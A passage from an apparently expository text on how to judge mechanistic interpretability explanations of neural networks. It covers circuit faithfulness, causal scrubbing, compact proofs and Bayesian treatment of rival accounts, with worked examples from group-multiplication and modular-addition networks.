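| Ablate at every word position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more sentences to calculate the averages | Higher |
| Test only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when it comes second |
| Average the percentages for each sentence instead of averaging the logit differences first | Higher |

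Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The circuit is defined by connections and word positions, so ablating other connections at those positions most closely matches its definition. Under that test, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did.

The order of averaging matters because a percentage can become very large when the network's logit difference is small. Suppose the network's differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2.25 for the network and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, some sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The original 87% is partly due to large errors in opposite directions cancelling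 out.

The choice of ablation also changes what the circuit has to do. Setting activations to zero deletes even the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply that information itself. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

Miller and colleagues show the same effect in a small transformer compiled from a known program. The program calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero ruins the calculation, but replacing its signal with one from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs in the correct circuit therefore depends on the kind of ablation. When researchers use the same kind to define the correct circuit and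 to search for it, three automatic methods recover it perfectly.

If one circuit scores 95% and another scores 87% under different ablations, the scores are poor evidence that the first circuit is the better explanation. This is a practical problem because no two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared had used the same procedure.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents five statistical tests based on similar criteria. Each test rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be improbable under it (a p-value below 0.05).

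| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The probability that the circuit outscores the network on a prompt is within 0.1 of one half | Cannot reject it |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the network's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Cannot reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing an irrelevant one, with probability above 0.9 | Cannot reject it for any connection |
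| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit with probability below 0.9 | Reject it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit, with probability at most 0.9 | Reject it |

For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues needed connections they could assume were irrelevant. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections, and measured how much the score changed.

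Two circuits compiled from known programs passed the first three tests. The GPT-2 circuit for the two-name task failed all three, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness. It was still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network. Of the three other circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, one passed two of these tests, another passed one, and the third passed none.

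False explanations can pass these tests for different reasons. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the network but not by how much, so a circuit that is slightly better on half the prompts and far worse on the rest would pass. The sufficiency test is easy to pass if the random circuits are small. When the partial necessity test used activations from altered prompts as replacements, removing the two-name circuit did more damage than removing the entire network. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit.

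A bad circuit also passes the first three tests if there are too few data to reject the null hypothesis. Suppose a correct circuit passes the equivalence test 95% of the time. If the test detects 80% of incorrect circuits, the other 20% pass, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20, or about 4.8. If it detects only 10%, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and passing is almost no evidence that the circuit is correct. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often bad circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests.

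### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Interchange-intervention accuracy scores a proposed algorithm instead of a set of components. Researchers swap the activations for one of its steps between many pairs of inputs, and count how often the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output / all swaps

High accuracy rules out many explanations that pass an ablation test, but incompatible algorithms can both score perfectly, as they did for XOR. A flexible enough mapping can also score highly even on an untrained network.

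Swaps that shouldn't change anything can also inflate the score. If a step has two possible values, two random inputs may share the same value about half the time, and the algorithm then predicts that the swap will have no effect. Suppose a researcher wrongly maps the step to activations that the network ignores. Swapping them never has any effect, so the prediction is right for all those pairs and the accuracy is at least about 50%. Counting only swaps that should change the answer would reduce this score to zero, if the network does the task correctly.

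A low score can also mislead. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers have to choose which mappings to test and can miss the real structure if they choose badly. A single failed mapping is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim about where the network carries out a step than against the algorithm itself. To reject the algorithm, a researcher would have to try enough mappings that one would probably have worked if the algorithm were correct.

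### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, simultaneously makes every replacement that an explanation permits. It illustrates the method with a network that takes three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C doesn't matter.

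If the explanation is right, A's activation on the input 5, 6, 7 should be interchangeable with its activation on 8, 0, 4, because the first numbers, 5 and 8, are both greater than 3. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that matters according to the explanation, it picks a random input that the explanation treats as equivalent, then repeats the process for the parts feeding into it. For parts that supposedly don't matter, it uses activations from random inputs.

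The score compares the network's average loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, before and after these replacements:

score = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss)

The score is 100% if scrubbing does no harm and 0% if it does as much harm as randomly shuffling the correct answers. A high score rules out many ways the network might depend on information the explanation omits. But *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, requires only that the average results before and after scrubbing be approximately equal, so errors on different inputs can cancel out, as with circuit faithfulness.

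Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The explanation has three claims: which heads inform the output, what two of these heads depend on, and what the third head depends on. The first and second claims together scored 88%, the first and third scored 84%, and all three scored 72%. Adding detail permits more replacements, which gives the explanation more chances to fail. The bare claim that the whole network matters permits no replacements inside it and scores 100%, so comparing explanations by score alone favours vague ones.

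False explanations can pass in other ways:

- If two features always occur together in the data, mistaking one for the other doesn't lower the score.
- If part of the network suppresses a rule of thumb that happens to work on the test data, an explanation that ignores the suppression can make the rule look more important than it is.
- If two activations vary together in a way that hurts performance, sampling them separately can improve the score.

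Redwood Research suggests countering the last two problems with an adversary, who would add whatever details change the score most.

Some months later, one of the method's authors commented that they regretted having thought they knew how to interpret its percentages. They couldn't tell whether a score of 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong, or mostly right but missing some minor factors. A later review by one of the authors still calls it by far the most reasonable measure available. But the review also says that its low scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and that researchers should instead judge techniques by their performance on practical tasks. A low score under a good measure can be informative, but the percentages don't show which parts of an explanation are wrong or how much the errors matter.

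### Description length

Marty and colleagues, as described earlier, judged learned rules by their total description length, and researchers can judge explanations in the same way:

total bits = bits for the explanation + bits for the data given the explanation

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this principle to sparse autoencoders. The explanation is the dictionary of features. For each activation, one must record which features are active, how strong they are, and any remaining error.

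Suppose one autoencoder has 1,024 features and uses 20 for each activation, while another has 16,384 and uses 15, and their errors are the same. Naming a feature takes 10 bits in the first dictionary and 14 in the second. With 8 bits for each feature's strength, an activation takes 20 × 18 = 360 bits with the first and 15 × 22 = 330 with the second. The larger dictionary saves 30 bits on every activation but takes longer to write down. If each feature is a list of 768 numbers of 8 bits, the extra features cost about 94 million bits, so the larger dictionary gives the shorter total only beyond about 3.1 million activations. (All these figures are invented.)

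A short total rules out dictionaries that are needlessly large, use too many features or leave large errors. It doesn't show that the network uses the features, because a direction can help compress activations even if later layers ignore it. A computer can also regenerate a random dictionary from its seed, so describing the dictionary adds almost nothing to the total. On a small data set, a random dictionary could therefore have the shortest total despite its larger errors.

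Description length is the only one of these scores that converts directly into a likelihood. If the code for the data comes from a probability distribution, an explanation that needs n fewer bits for the data makes the data 2ⁿ times as probable. By this rule, the 30-bit saving on a single activation would favour the larger dictionary by more than a billion to one. That ratio would be meaningful only if one of the dictionaries, with its assumptions about errors, described exactly how the activations arise. When both are approximations, the ratio shows which one compresses better, but not which one contains the network's own features.

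### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some value b. They judge the proof by its length, measured by the number of calculations, and by its tightness:

tightness = b / true accuracy

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guarantee. A proof has to assume that unexplained parts behave in the worst possible way, while other methods replace those parts with averages or random activations.

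Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. A proof can check all of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences, but understanding the mechanism makes it possible to check far fewer cases.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
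| Check every sequence | 0.9992 | About 140 trillion |
| Use the separate pathways through the network | 0.953 | About 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 0.702 | About 2 million |
| The same, with one less careful way of adding up effects | 0.349 | About 2 million |
| Simplify one pathway and bound the remainder crudely | 0.000003 | About 2 million |

A correct proof guarantees the bound on the network's accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true. Checking every input sequence gives the tightest bound without any explanation, so a tight bound is evidence for an explanation only when the proof is short. Even then, the proof supports only the claims it relies on. For example, adding a false account of why the network attends more to larger numbers changes neither the bound nor the proof's length if the proof never uses that account.

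A loose bound is weak evidence against an explanation, because small unexplained errors in several matrices can add up to a huge error in the worst case even if they mostly cancel in practice. The last proof in the table, for example, guarantees almost nothing about networks that are right more than 99.9% of the time. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short account of why such errors cancel, which would make the method hard to use on large networks. Researchers have since tried the method on networks trained on group algebra.

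Still, better explanations do seem to give tighter bounds when the type of proof stays the same. One simplification is that attention depends only on the size of each number. Networks that fit this pattern more closely tended to have tighter bounds. For the proof with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

### The same three choices behind each score

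*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines identifiability in terms of three choices (the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error), and these scores depend on the same three. The first three rows of the table follow the paper's classification, and causal scrubbing fits it too.

| Method | Questions about the network | Allowed explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear maps | Wrong labels |
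| Circuit faithfulness | What is the output when everything outside the circuit is ablated? | Parts of the network's graph | Difference between the outputs' probabilities |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy | What is the output after a random swap? | Mappings from an algorithm's steps to activations | 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one |
| Causal scrubbing | How well does the network perform after every permitted replacement? | Algorithms matched to the network's parts | Change in average loss |

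In this scheme, interchange-intervention accuracy is one minus the average error. Description length also counts the length of the explanation itself, and compact proofs use the worst-case error instead of the average.

Faithfulness scores for rival circuits are hard to compare because each score comes from a different experiment, in which everything outside that circuit is ablated. Bayes' rule requires the probability of both scores under each hypothesis. Suppose circuit 1 scores 90% and circuit 2 scores 80%, but circuit 1 contains all of circuit 2 plus some unnecessary parts. Circuit 1 might then be expected to score higher even if circuit 2 were correct, in which case the ten-point lead would be little or no evidence for circuit 1.

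### From a score to a likelihood ratio

A calibration set, a collection of explanations already known to be correct or incorrect, can show how much a score should change a credence. In an invented example, 60% of the correct explanations and 20% of the incorrect ones score above 0.85. A score above 0.85 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so an explanation that scores 0.87 goes from a prior of 0.3 to a credence of 0.56. A lower score has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and reduces the credence from 0.3 to 0.18. A different prior or calibration set would give different credences.

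A single cutoff also discards information. The next table divides the same invented calibration set more finely.

| Score | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations | Likelihood ratio | Credence from a prior of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 50% | 8% | 6.25 | 0.73 |
| Above 1.00 | 10% | 12% | 0.83 | 0.26 |

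In this set, a score above 1.00 is weak evidence against an explanation, so a higher score isn't always better evidence. We don't know whether real circuits follow this pattern.

The incorrect explanations in the set have to be plausible, because a researcher is rarely choosing between a proposed circuit and a random one. The more serious rivals resemble the simplified two-name circuit, which left out parts of the mechanism and had a smaller faithfulness gap. If the incorrect explanations were random circuits, perhaps only 1% would score above 0.85, and the ratio would appear to be 60. The calibration explanations should also come from the same kind of search as the explanation being judged, because a search that selects for high scores will produce incorrect explanations with high scores.

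The pairs of circuits that Geng and colleagues compared, described earlier, come close to a real calibration set. Suppose the faithfulness score ranks the wrong circuit higher in a new pair as often as it did in their pretrained models. If the replacements are activations from other prompts, a higher ranking is then evidence that the circuit is better, with a likelihood ratio between 12 and 22 to 1. If the replacements are zeros, the highest error rate, 53.4%, gives a ratio of 0.87, so a higher ranking would be slight evidence against the circuit. These ratios are about which circuit better matches the network's answers on new prompts, not which is the true mechanism.

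Each method would need something different before its output could enter Bayes' rule.

| Method | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness, completeness and minimality | Score distributions for correct circuits and plausible incorrect ones, with the same ablation and the same search for sets to remove |
| Hypothesis tests for circuits | The probability of passing for particular kinds of wrong circuit, as well as for correct ones |
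| Interchange-intervention accuracy | Scores of wrong algorithms with equally flexible mappings, on swaps that should change the answer |
| Causal scrubbing | Scores of correct and incorrect explanations that are equally detailed |
| Description length | A probability model that treats every dictionary as an approximation, and separate evidence that the network uses the features |
| Compact proofs | How often correct and incorrect explanations give bounds this tight with proofs this short |

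*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* outlines a more direct approach, which applies Bayes' rule to the recorded activations and outputs without using the score. It is difficult to state how probable each explanation makes those activations and outputs. Taken literally, the explanation "this circuit does the whole task" predicts a faithfulness of 100%, so a score of 87% would refute it. To keep the explanation as a candidate, researchers have to specify how probable each possible shortfall is.

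Predictions about new behaviour are often easier to use, because rival explanations can give different probabilities for the same result. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 Small relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, the network gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. If, for illustration, this result had a probability of 0.8 under the circuit explanation and 0.4 under the alternatives, it would double the odds in the circuit's favour. The ratio shouldn't be much larger, since Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

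## Explanations nobody has thought of yet

A scoring method can only rank the explanations that someone has proposed. If all of them are false, the winner is false too, however high its score. Van Fraassen used this point against inference to the best explanation, warning that the chosen explanation may be "the best of a bad lot". Something similar has happened in interpretability, with networks small enough to test on every possible input.

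### The bad lot objection and the replies to it

The objection would hold even if the best possible explanation of any evidence were always true. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, points out that people can choose only among the explanations they have come up with. To conclude that the best of these is true, they must also assume that the truth is probably among them. The same requirement follows from probability theory. If there is a 0.4 probability that the true explanation is among them, none of them can have a credence above 0.4.

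Some philosophers reject the objection entirely. Peter Lipton suggested comparing a hypothesis with its own negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers with the example of someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. The hypothesis that someone broke in explains all of this and its negation explains none of it, so the break-in wins the comparison. But any other story that accounted for the mess would also beat its own negation, since merely denying the story wouldn't account for the mess.

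Lipton also argued that people who can reliably pick the best explanation from a list must already tend to think of true ones. Dellsén rejects this argument, and Iranzo (2001) finds it unconvincing in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*. It seems particularly weak for neural networks, where a good intervention can show that one circuit is a better explanation than another without suggesting a third. Iranzo still rejects van Fraassen's objection, partly because people can be justified in believing an explanation without comparing it with rivals. Jonah Schupbach's defence is that bad inputs are not a flaw in a rule of inference, just as false premises are not a flaw in logic. That may be a good defence of the rule, but a researcher still has to judge how likely the list is to include the true explanation.

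Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that people may infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, which usually happens late in an inquiry.

Park (2023), in *The Supremacy of IBE over Bayesian Conditionalization*, argues that the objection also threatens Bayes' rule, because a hypothesis can be the best of a bad lot no matter how much updating raises its probability. This is true if a researcher's credences in the proposed explanations add up to 1. But Bayes' rule doesn't require that, so a researcher can reserve some credence for explanations nobody has proposed. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, argues that the objection works only if the truth is always more likely to lie among the unproposed explanations than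 among those under consideration. There is no obvious reason to think this always holds, so researchers need to decide in each case how much credence to reserve.

### The catch-all hypothesis

The catch-all hypothesis says that none of the explanations so far proposed is correct. A researcher can base its prior on how often earlier lists of explanations turned out to be incomplete. Its likelihood is harder to set, because it is an average over explanations that nobody can list:

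P(e | catch-all) = Σⱼ P(e | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ | catch-all)

Here each Hⱼ is an explanation that nobody has proposed. A researcher who doesn't know what these explanations are can't calculate how probable each one makes a result, or how much weight to give it.

Researchers can compare named explanations without knowing how probable a result is under the explanations nobody has thought of. Suppose explanations A and B have credences of 0.5 and 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 goes to a catch-all for every other explanation. If a result has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, the odds of A to B become 0.40 to 0.06, or about 6.7 to 1, whatever the result's probability under the catch-all. But the credence in A depends on that probability, and could be anything from 0.61, if the result were certain under the catch-all, to 0.87, if it were impossible. A researcher who left out the catch-all would also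 get 0.87, so leaving it out amounts to assuming that no unknown explanation could have produced the result.

The catch-all can't make every outcome of an experiment probable, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. If an experiment has ten possible outcomes and a researcher has no idea which ones an unknown mechanism would make more likely, a likelihood of 0.1 for each is reasonable. If a specific explanation gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.8, its odds against the catch-all would then rise by a factor of 8. Precise predictions that come true are therefore the best way to lower the catch-all's probability, while a result that almost any mechanism would produce barely changes it.

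### Two accounts of networks that multiply permutations

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards in a row, and doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Because they combine this way and each has an inverse that undoes it, the rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group, in this case S₅. Two teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer, to take any two rearrangements and output their combination.

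Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks in terms of representations. A representation assigns a matrix, or square grid of numbers, to each rearrangement, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. On their account, the network does the following:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into their matrices.
2. It multiplies the matrices, which gives the matrix for the combination ab.
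3. For each possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal.

The diagonal sum is highest when c is the right answer, because undoing the right answer leaves the cards where they started. For example, the matrix for a rotation by an angle θ has a diagonal sum of 2 cos θ, which is greatest when there is no rotation.

The output scores of Chughtai and colleagues' main network fitted this account well. Two patterns, one for each of two representations, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and keeping only those patterns reduced the loss on test data by 70%. The embeddings could have used 120 dimensions but used only 17, the number the two representations need. The researchers also extracted the product matrices from the hidden neurons and found that ablating the parts their account relied on ruined performance, while ablating the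 rest did not harm it.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues concluded instead that each neuron helps to rule out one coset. A coset is a particular kind of subset of a group, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the card in place 1 to place 5.

For example, one neuron adds two numbers. The first number depends on where the first rearrangement moves the card in place 1, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5. The second number depends on which place the second rearrangement moves to place 5, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. If the card goes from place 1 to place 2 and then from place 2 to place 5, the numbers are 2 and −2, which add up to zero. Any other total means that the combination doesn't move the card from place 1 to place 5. The neuron outputs only positive totals, so another neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect the negative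 ones. Twenty-five facts of this kind, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify the combination.

Stander and colleagues found that more than 99.2% of neurons, in 228 networks trained to rearrange five or six objects, had activations that clustered by coset. Removing the neurons that didn't cluster lowered the accuracy of only two of the 128 S₅ networks, to 99% and 98%. They then intervened on the S₅ networks:

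| Intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the weights for the first and second inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Let neurons output the size of a negative total instead of zero | 100%, with a lower loss |

The coset account predicts the last result, because on that account only whether a total is zero should matter. The representation-based account gives no reason to expect this result.

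Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the evidence for representations fits cosets equally well. They proved that if a network counts how many cosets two rearrangements share, its output scores will correlate with the diagonal sums even though it never multiplies matrices. The 84.8% figure is therefore about equally likely under either account, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1. They found no sign of the matrices or their multiplication, except for a representation that only records whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

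### The structure that both accounts missed

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined the same kind of network and concluded that both teams had described single neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. The missing structure is a small set of arrows that the matrices of a representation permute. The main S₅ example has five arrows, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the matrix for each rearrangement of the cards rearranges the arrows in the same way. For the rearrangements of four objects, the arrows can point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

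Each neuron corresponds to a pair of arrows, and a complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs. Such a circuit treats all 14,400 possible inputs alike, so checking an idealised version of it on one input checks it on all of them.

The arrows account for the earlier findings. A neuron's input weights are combinations of the entries of a representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. They are also the same for all rearrangements that move an arrow to the same place, and these rearrangements form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that a single neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they have the arrow structure. Neither team had described how the input weights relate to the output weights, or how the neurons relate to one another.

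The new account also explained a puzzling finding by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set has five arrows for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

To test their account on 100 newly trained S₅ networks, Wu and colleagues turned it into compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy with less calculation than checking every input. For 45% of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. Proofs based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for every network, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the account based on representations either.

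They warn against treating the 0% as strong evidence against cosets, because their translation of that account into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They are equally cautious about the interventions that seemed to favour cosets, because repeating them on a network for which the coset account couldn't be right gave results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results that favoured it were only weak evidence for it.

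The new account is also incomplete. Its guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for about half. Inspection showed that 45% of the networks didn't fit the account, for instance because they lacked neurons for some pairs of arrows. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks, so the catch-all deserves substantial credence for the others.

Later research has built on the reconciliation. The theoretical paper *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the two older accounts as unified and derives a condition essentially equivalent to the main claim of Wu and colleagues. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), Jeong, Kim and Hwang used the group's representations to predict, before training, which directions the embeddings would end up using. Networks restricted to those directions from the start learned S₅ in a median of 150 steps instead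 of 64,050. They also proved that a network allowed only the odd-or-even representation could get at most one in 60 of all possible inputs right. These results are good evidence that the networks need suitable representations, but they provide little evidence about how the neurons combine them.

### Replaying the dispute with a catch-all

A hypothetical researcher in 2024 has read both accounts but not the paper by Wu and colleagues. The researcher treats each account as a claim about the whole mechanism, so at most one can be true. The researcher then discovers that the neurons come in complete sets with matching input and output weights. The numbers below are invented.

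| Hypothesis | Credence before | Probability of the finding | Credence after | Credence without a catch-all, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representations | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Cosets | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Catch-all | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.71 | – |

The products of prior and likelihood are 0.0225, 0.0175 and 0.10, which add up to 0.14, so the probability of the catch-all rises to 0.10 / 0.14, or about 0.71. Without a catch-all, the probabilities of the two accounts would not change, because the finding was equally improbable under both, and the researcher would go on believing that one of them must be right.

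The conclusion depends on the 0.50 probability of the finding under the catch-all, which is the hardest number to justify. If that probability were 0.20, the probability of the catch-all would rise only to 0.50, and if it were 0.05, the catch-all would stay at 0.20. Any sufficiently detailed result is improbable under every hypothesis, so a result's improbability under the known accounts isn't enough to favor the catch-all. The researcher also needs a reason to think that an unknown mechanism would make the result more probable, such as a regularity in the weights that looks too neat to be an accident.

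When someone proposes a new explanation, its prior should be taken from the catch-all's prior. Suppose the researcher assigns the arrow account half of the original 0.20, and decides that the finding had a probability of 0.9 under that account and 0.1 under the remaining unknown explanations. These average 0.5, as before. The arrow account's posterior is then 0.09 / 0.14, or about 0.64, and the smaller catch-all's is about 0.07. Starting the arrow account at 0.71 and then updating on the finding again would count the finding twice. A prior chosen with hindsight is also suspect, which is one reason the proofs for 100 new networks are useful.

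A prior of 0.20 for the catch-all seems low for the first few accounts of a language model. Two teams examined tiny networks with full access to the weights and a complete mathematical theory of the task, and both missed part of the mechanism. Researchers studying a language model also have the weights, but the network is far larger and they have no complete theory of its task. The evidence from the tiny networks is only one case, however, and it is well known because the two teams' accounts conflicted.

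### The Clock and the Pizza

A similar dispute concerned networks that add numbers on a clock face with 59 hours. Researchers had explained the small transformer mentioned earlier, which adds using waves, by what is now called the Clock algorithm, which places each number on a circle and adds the angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a slightly different transformer uses another method, which they called the Pizza algorithm.

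The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and both midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8, so that line stands for the answer 4. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the answers are different. Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

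For a circle on which neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart, the algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance is low if the score for the right answer depends mainly on the distance between a and b, as it should for the Pizza. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b, and should be close to 100% for the Pizza. They compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight.

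| Measure | Uniform attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports that when one circle in the network with uniform attention was isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the resulting scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Gradually mixing the two kinds of attention produced a fairly sharp change from one algorithm to the other, with possible hybrids in between.

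These results strongly favoured the Pizza over the Clock for networks with uniform attention, but the same study also gave reasons to keep a large probability on the catch-all hypothesis. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings of the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, which neither algorithm describes.

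*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) then found that the output of a supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. This was because each neuron also responded weakly at double its main frequency, which strengthened the right answer where the Pizza is weak. The paper also showed that the hidden layer, which earlier accounts had left unexplained, approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve.

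Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, whose December 2025 revision covers both architectures, argue that the two kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm after all. Instead of studying neurons one at a time, they grouped together all the neurons with the same frequency. Before the non-linear step, the input to a neuron in such a group is approximately:

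cos(2πfa/59 + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/59 + φ₂)

Here f is the frequency, and φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group's inputs provably form a flat disc, the shape the Pizza algorithm uses. If the shifts are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. The circle that the Clock algorithm is supposed to produce can't occur under either condition.

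Researchers downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that it also contained a disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variation. To check that this was typical, they trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. If the shifts are equal, a neuron activates most when the two inputs are the same number. They then compared the architectures' distributions of these pairs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. For comparison, they included a network without attention that receives its two inputs side by side and forms a torus.

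| Architectures compared | Strongest inputs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and ordinary attention | 0.02–0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Uniform attention and side by side | 0.20–0.21 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Ordinary attention and side by side | 0.17–0.19 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

The two kinds of attention are nearly indistinguishable when compared by the strongest inputs. A separate analysis counted the holes in the shapes at each layer (a disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops around a hollow). In 100 networks of each architecture and depth, both kinds of attention mostly produced discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers.

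This is strong evidence that the two architectures use the same family of shapes, but weaker evidence that they compute in the same way. The two measures from 2023 don't always separate the architectures, but a discrepancy of 0.78 in gradient symmetricity is large and fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that they are very close under all metrics. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond to a further wave, which combines the inputs as the Clock does. The pure Clock is probably rare or absent in these networks, but ordinary attention probably still changes the computation somewhat.

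### When accounts compete and when they don't

Two accounts exclude each other only if they cannot both be true of the same network. Wu and colleagues found that both "each neuron's weights come from one representation" and "each neuron's weights are constant across cosets" were true of every network they examined, although the two had sounded like rival claims. A researcher could consistently have given each a credence of 0.9. Dividing 0.80 between them, as in the replay, would have put too little credence in two true claims. Dividing credence makes sense only between the stronger claims that the network works solely by multiplying matrices and that it works solely by testing for cosets.

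The Clock and the Pizza are incompatible formulas for a single circle, because the scores either shrink when the inputs are far apart or they don't. But a network could use one formula on some circles and the other on the rest. The two may also be versions of one algorithm at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes that all these networks use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Each frequency in the networks narrows down the answer in a similar but rougher way, and a few frequencies together are enough to identify it.

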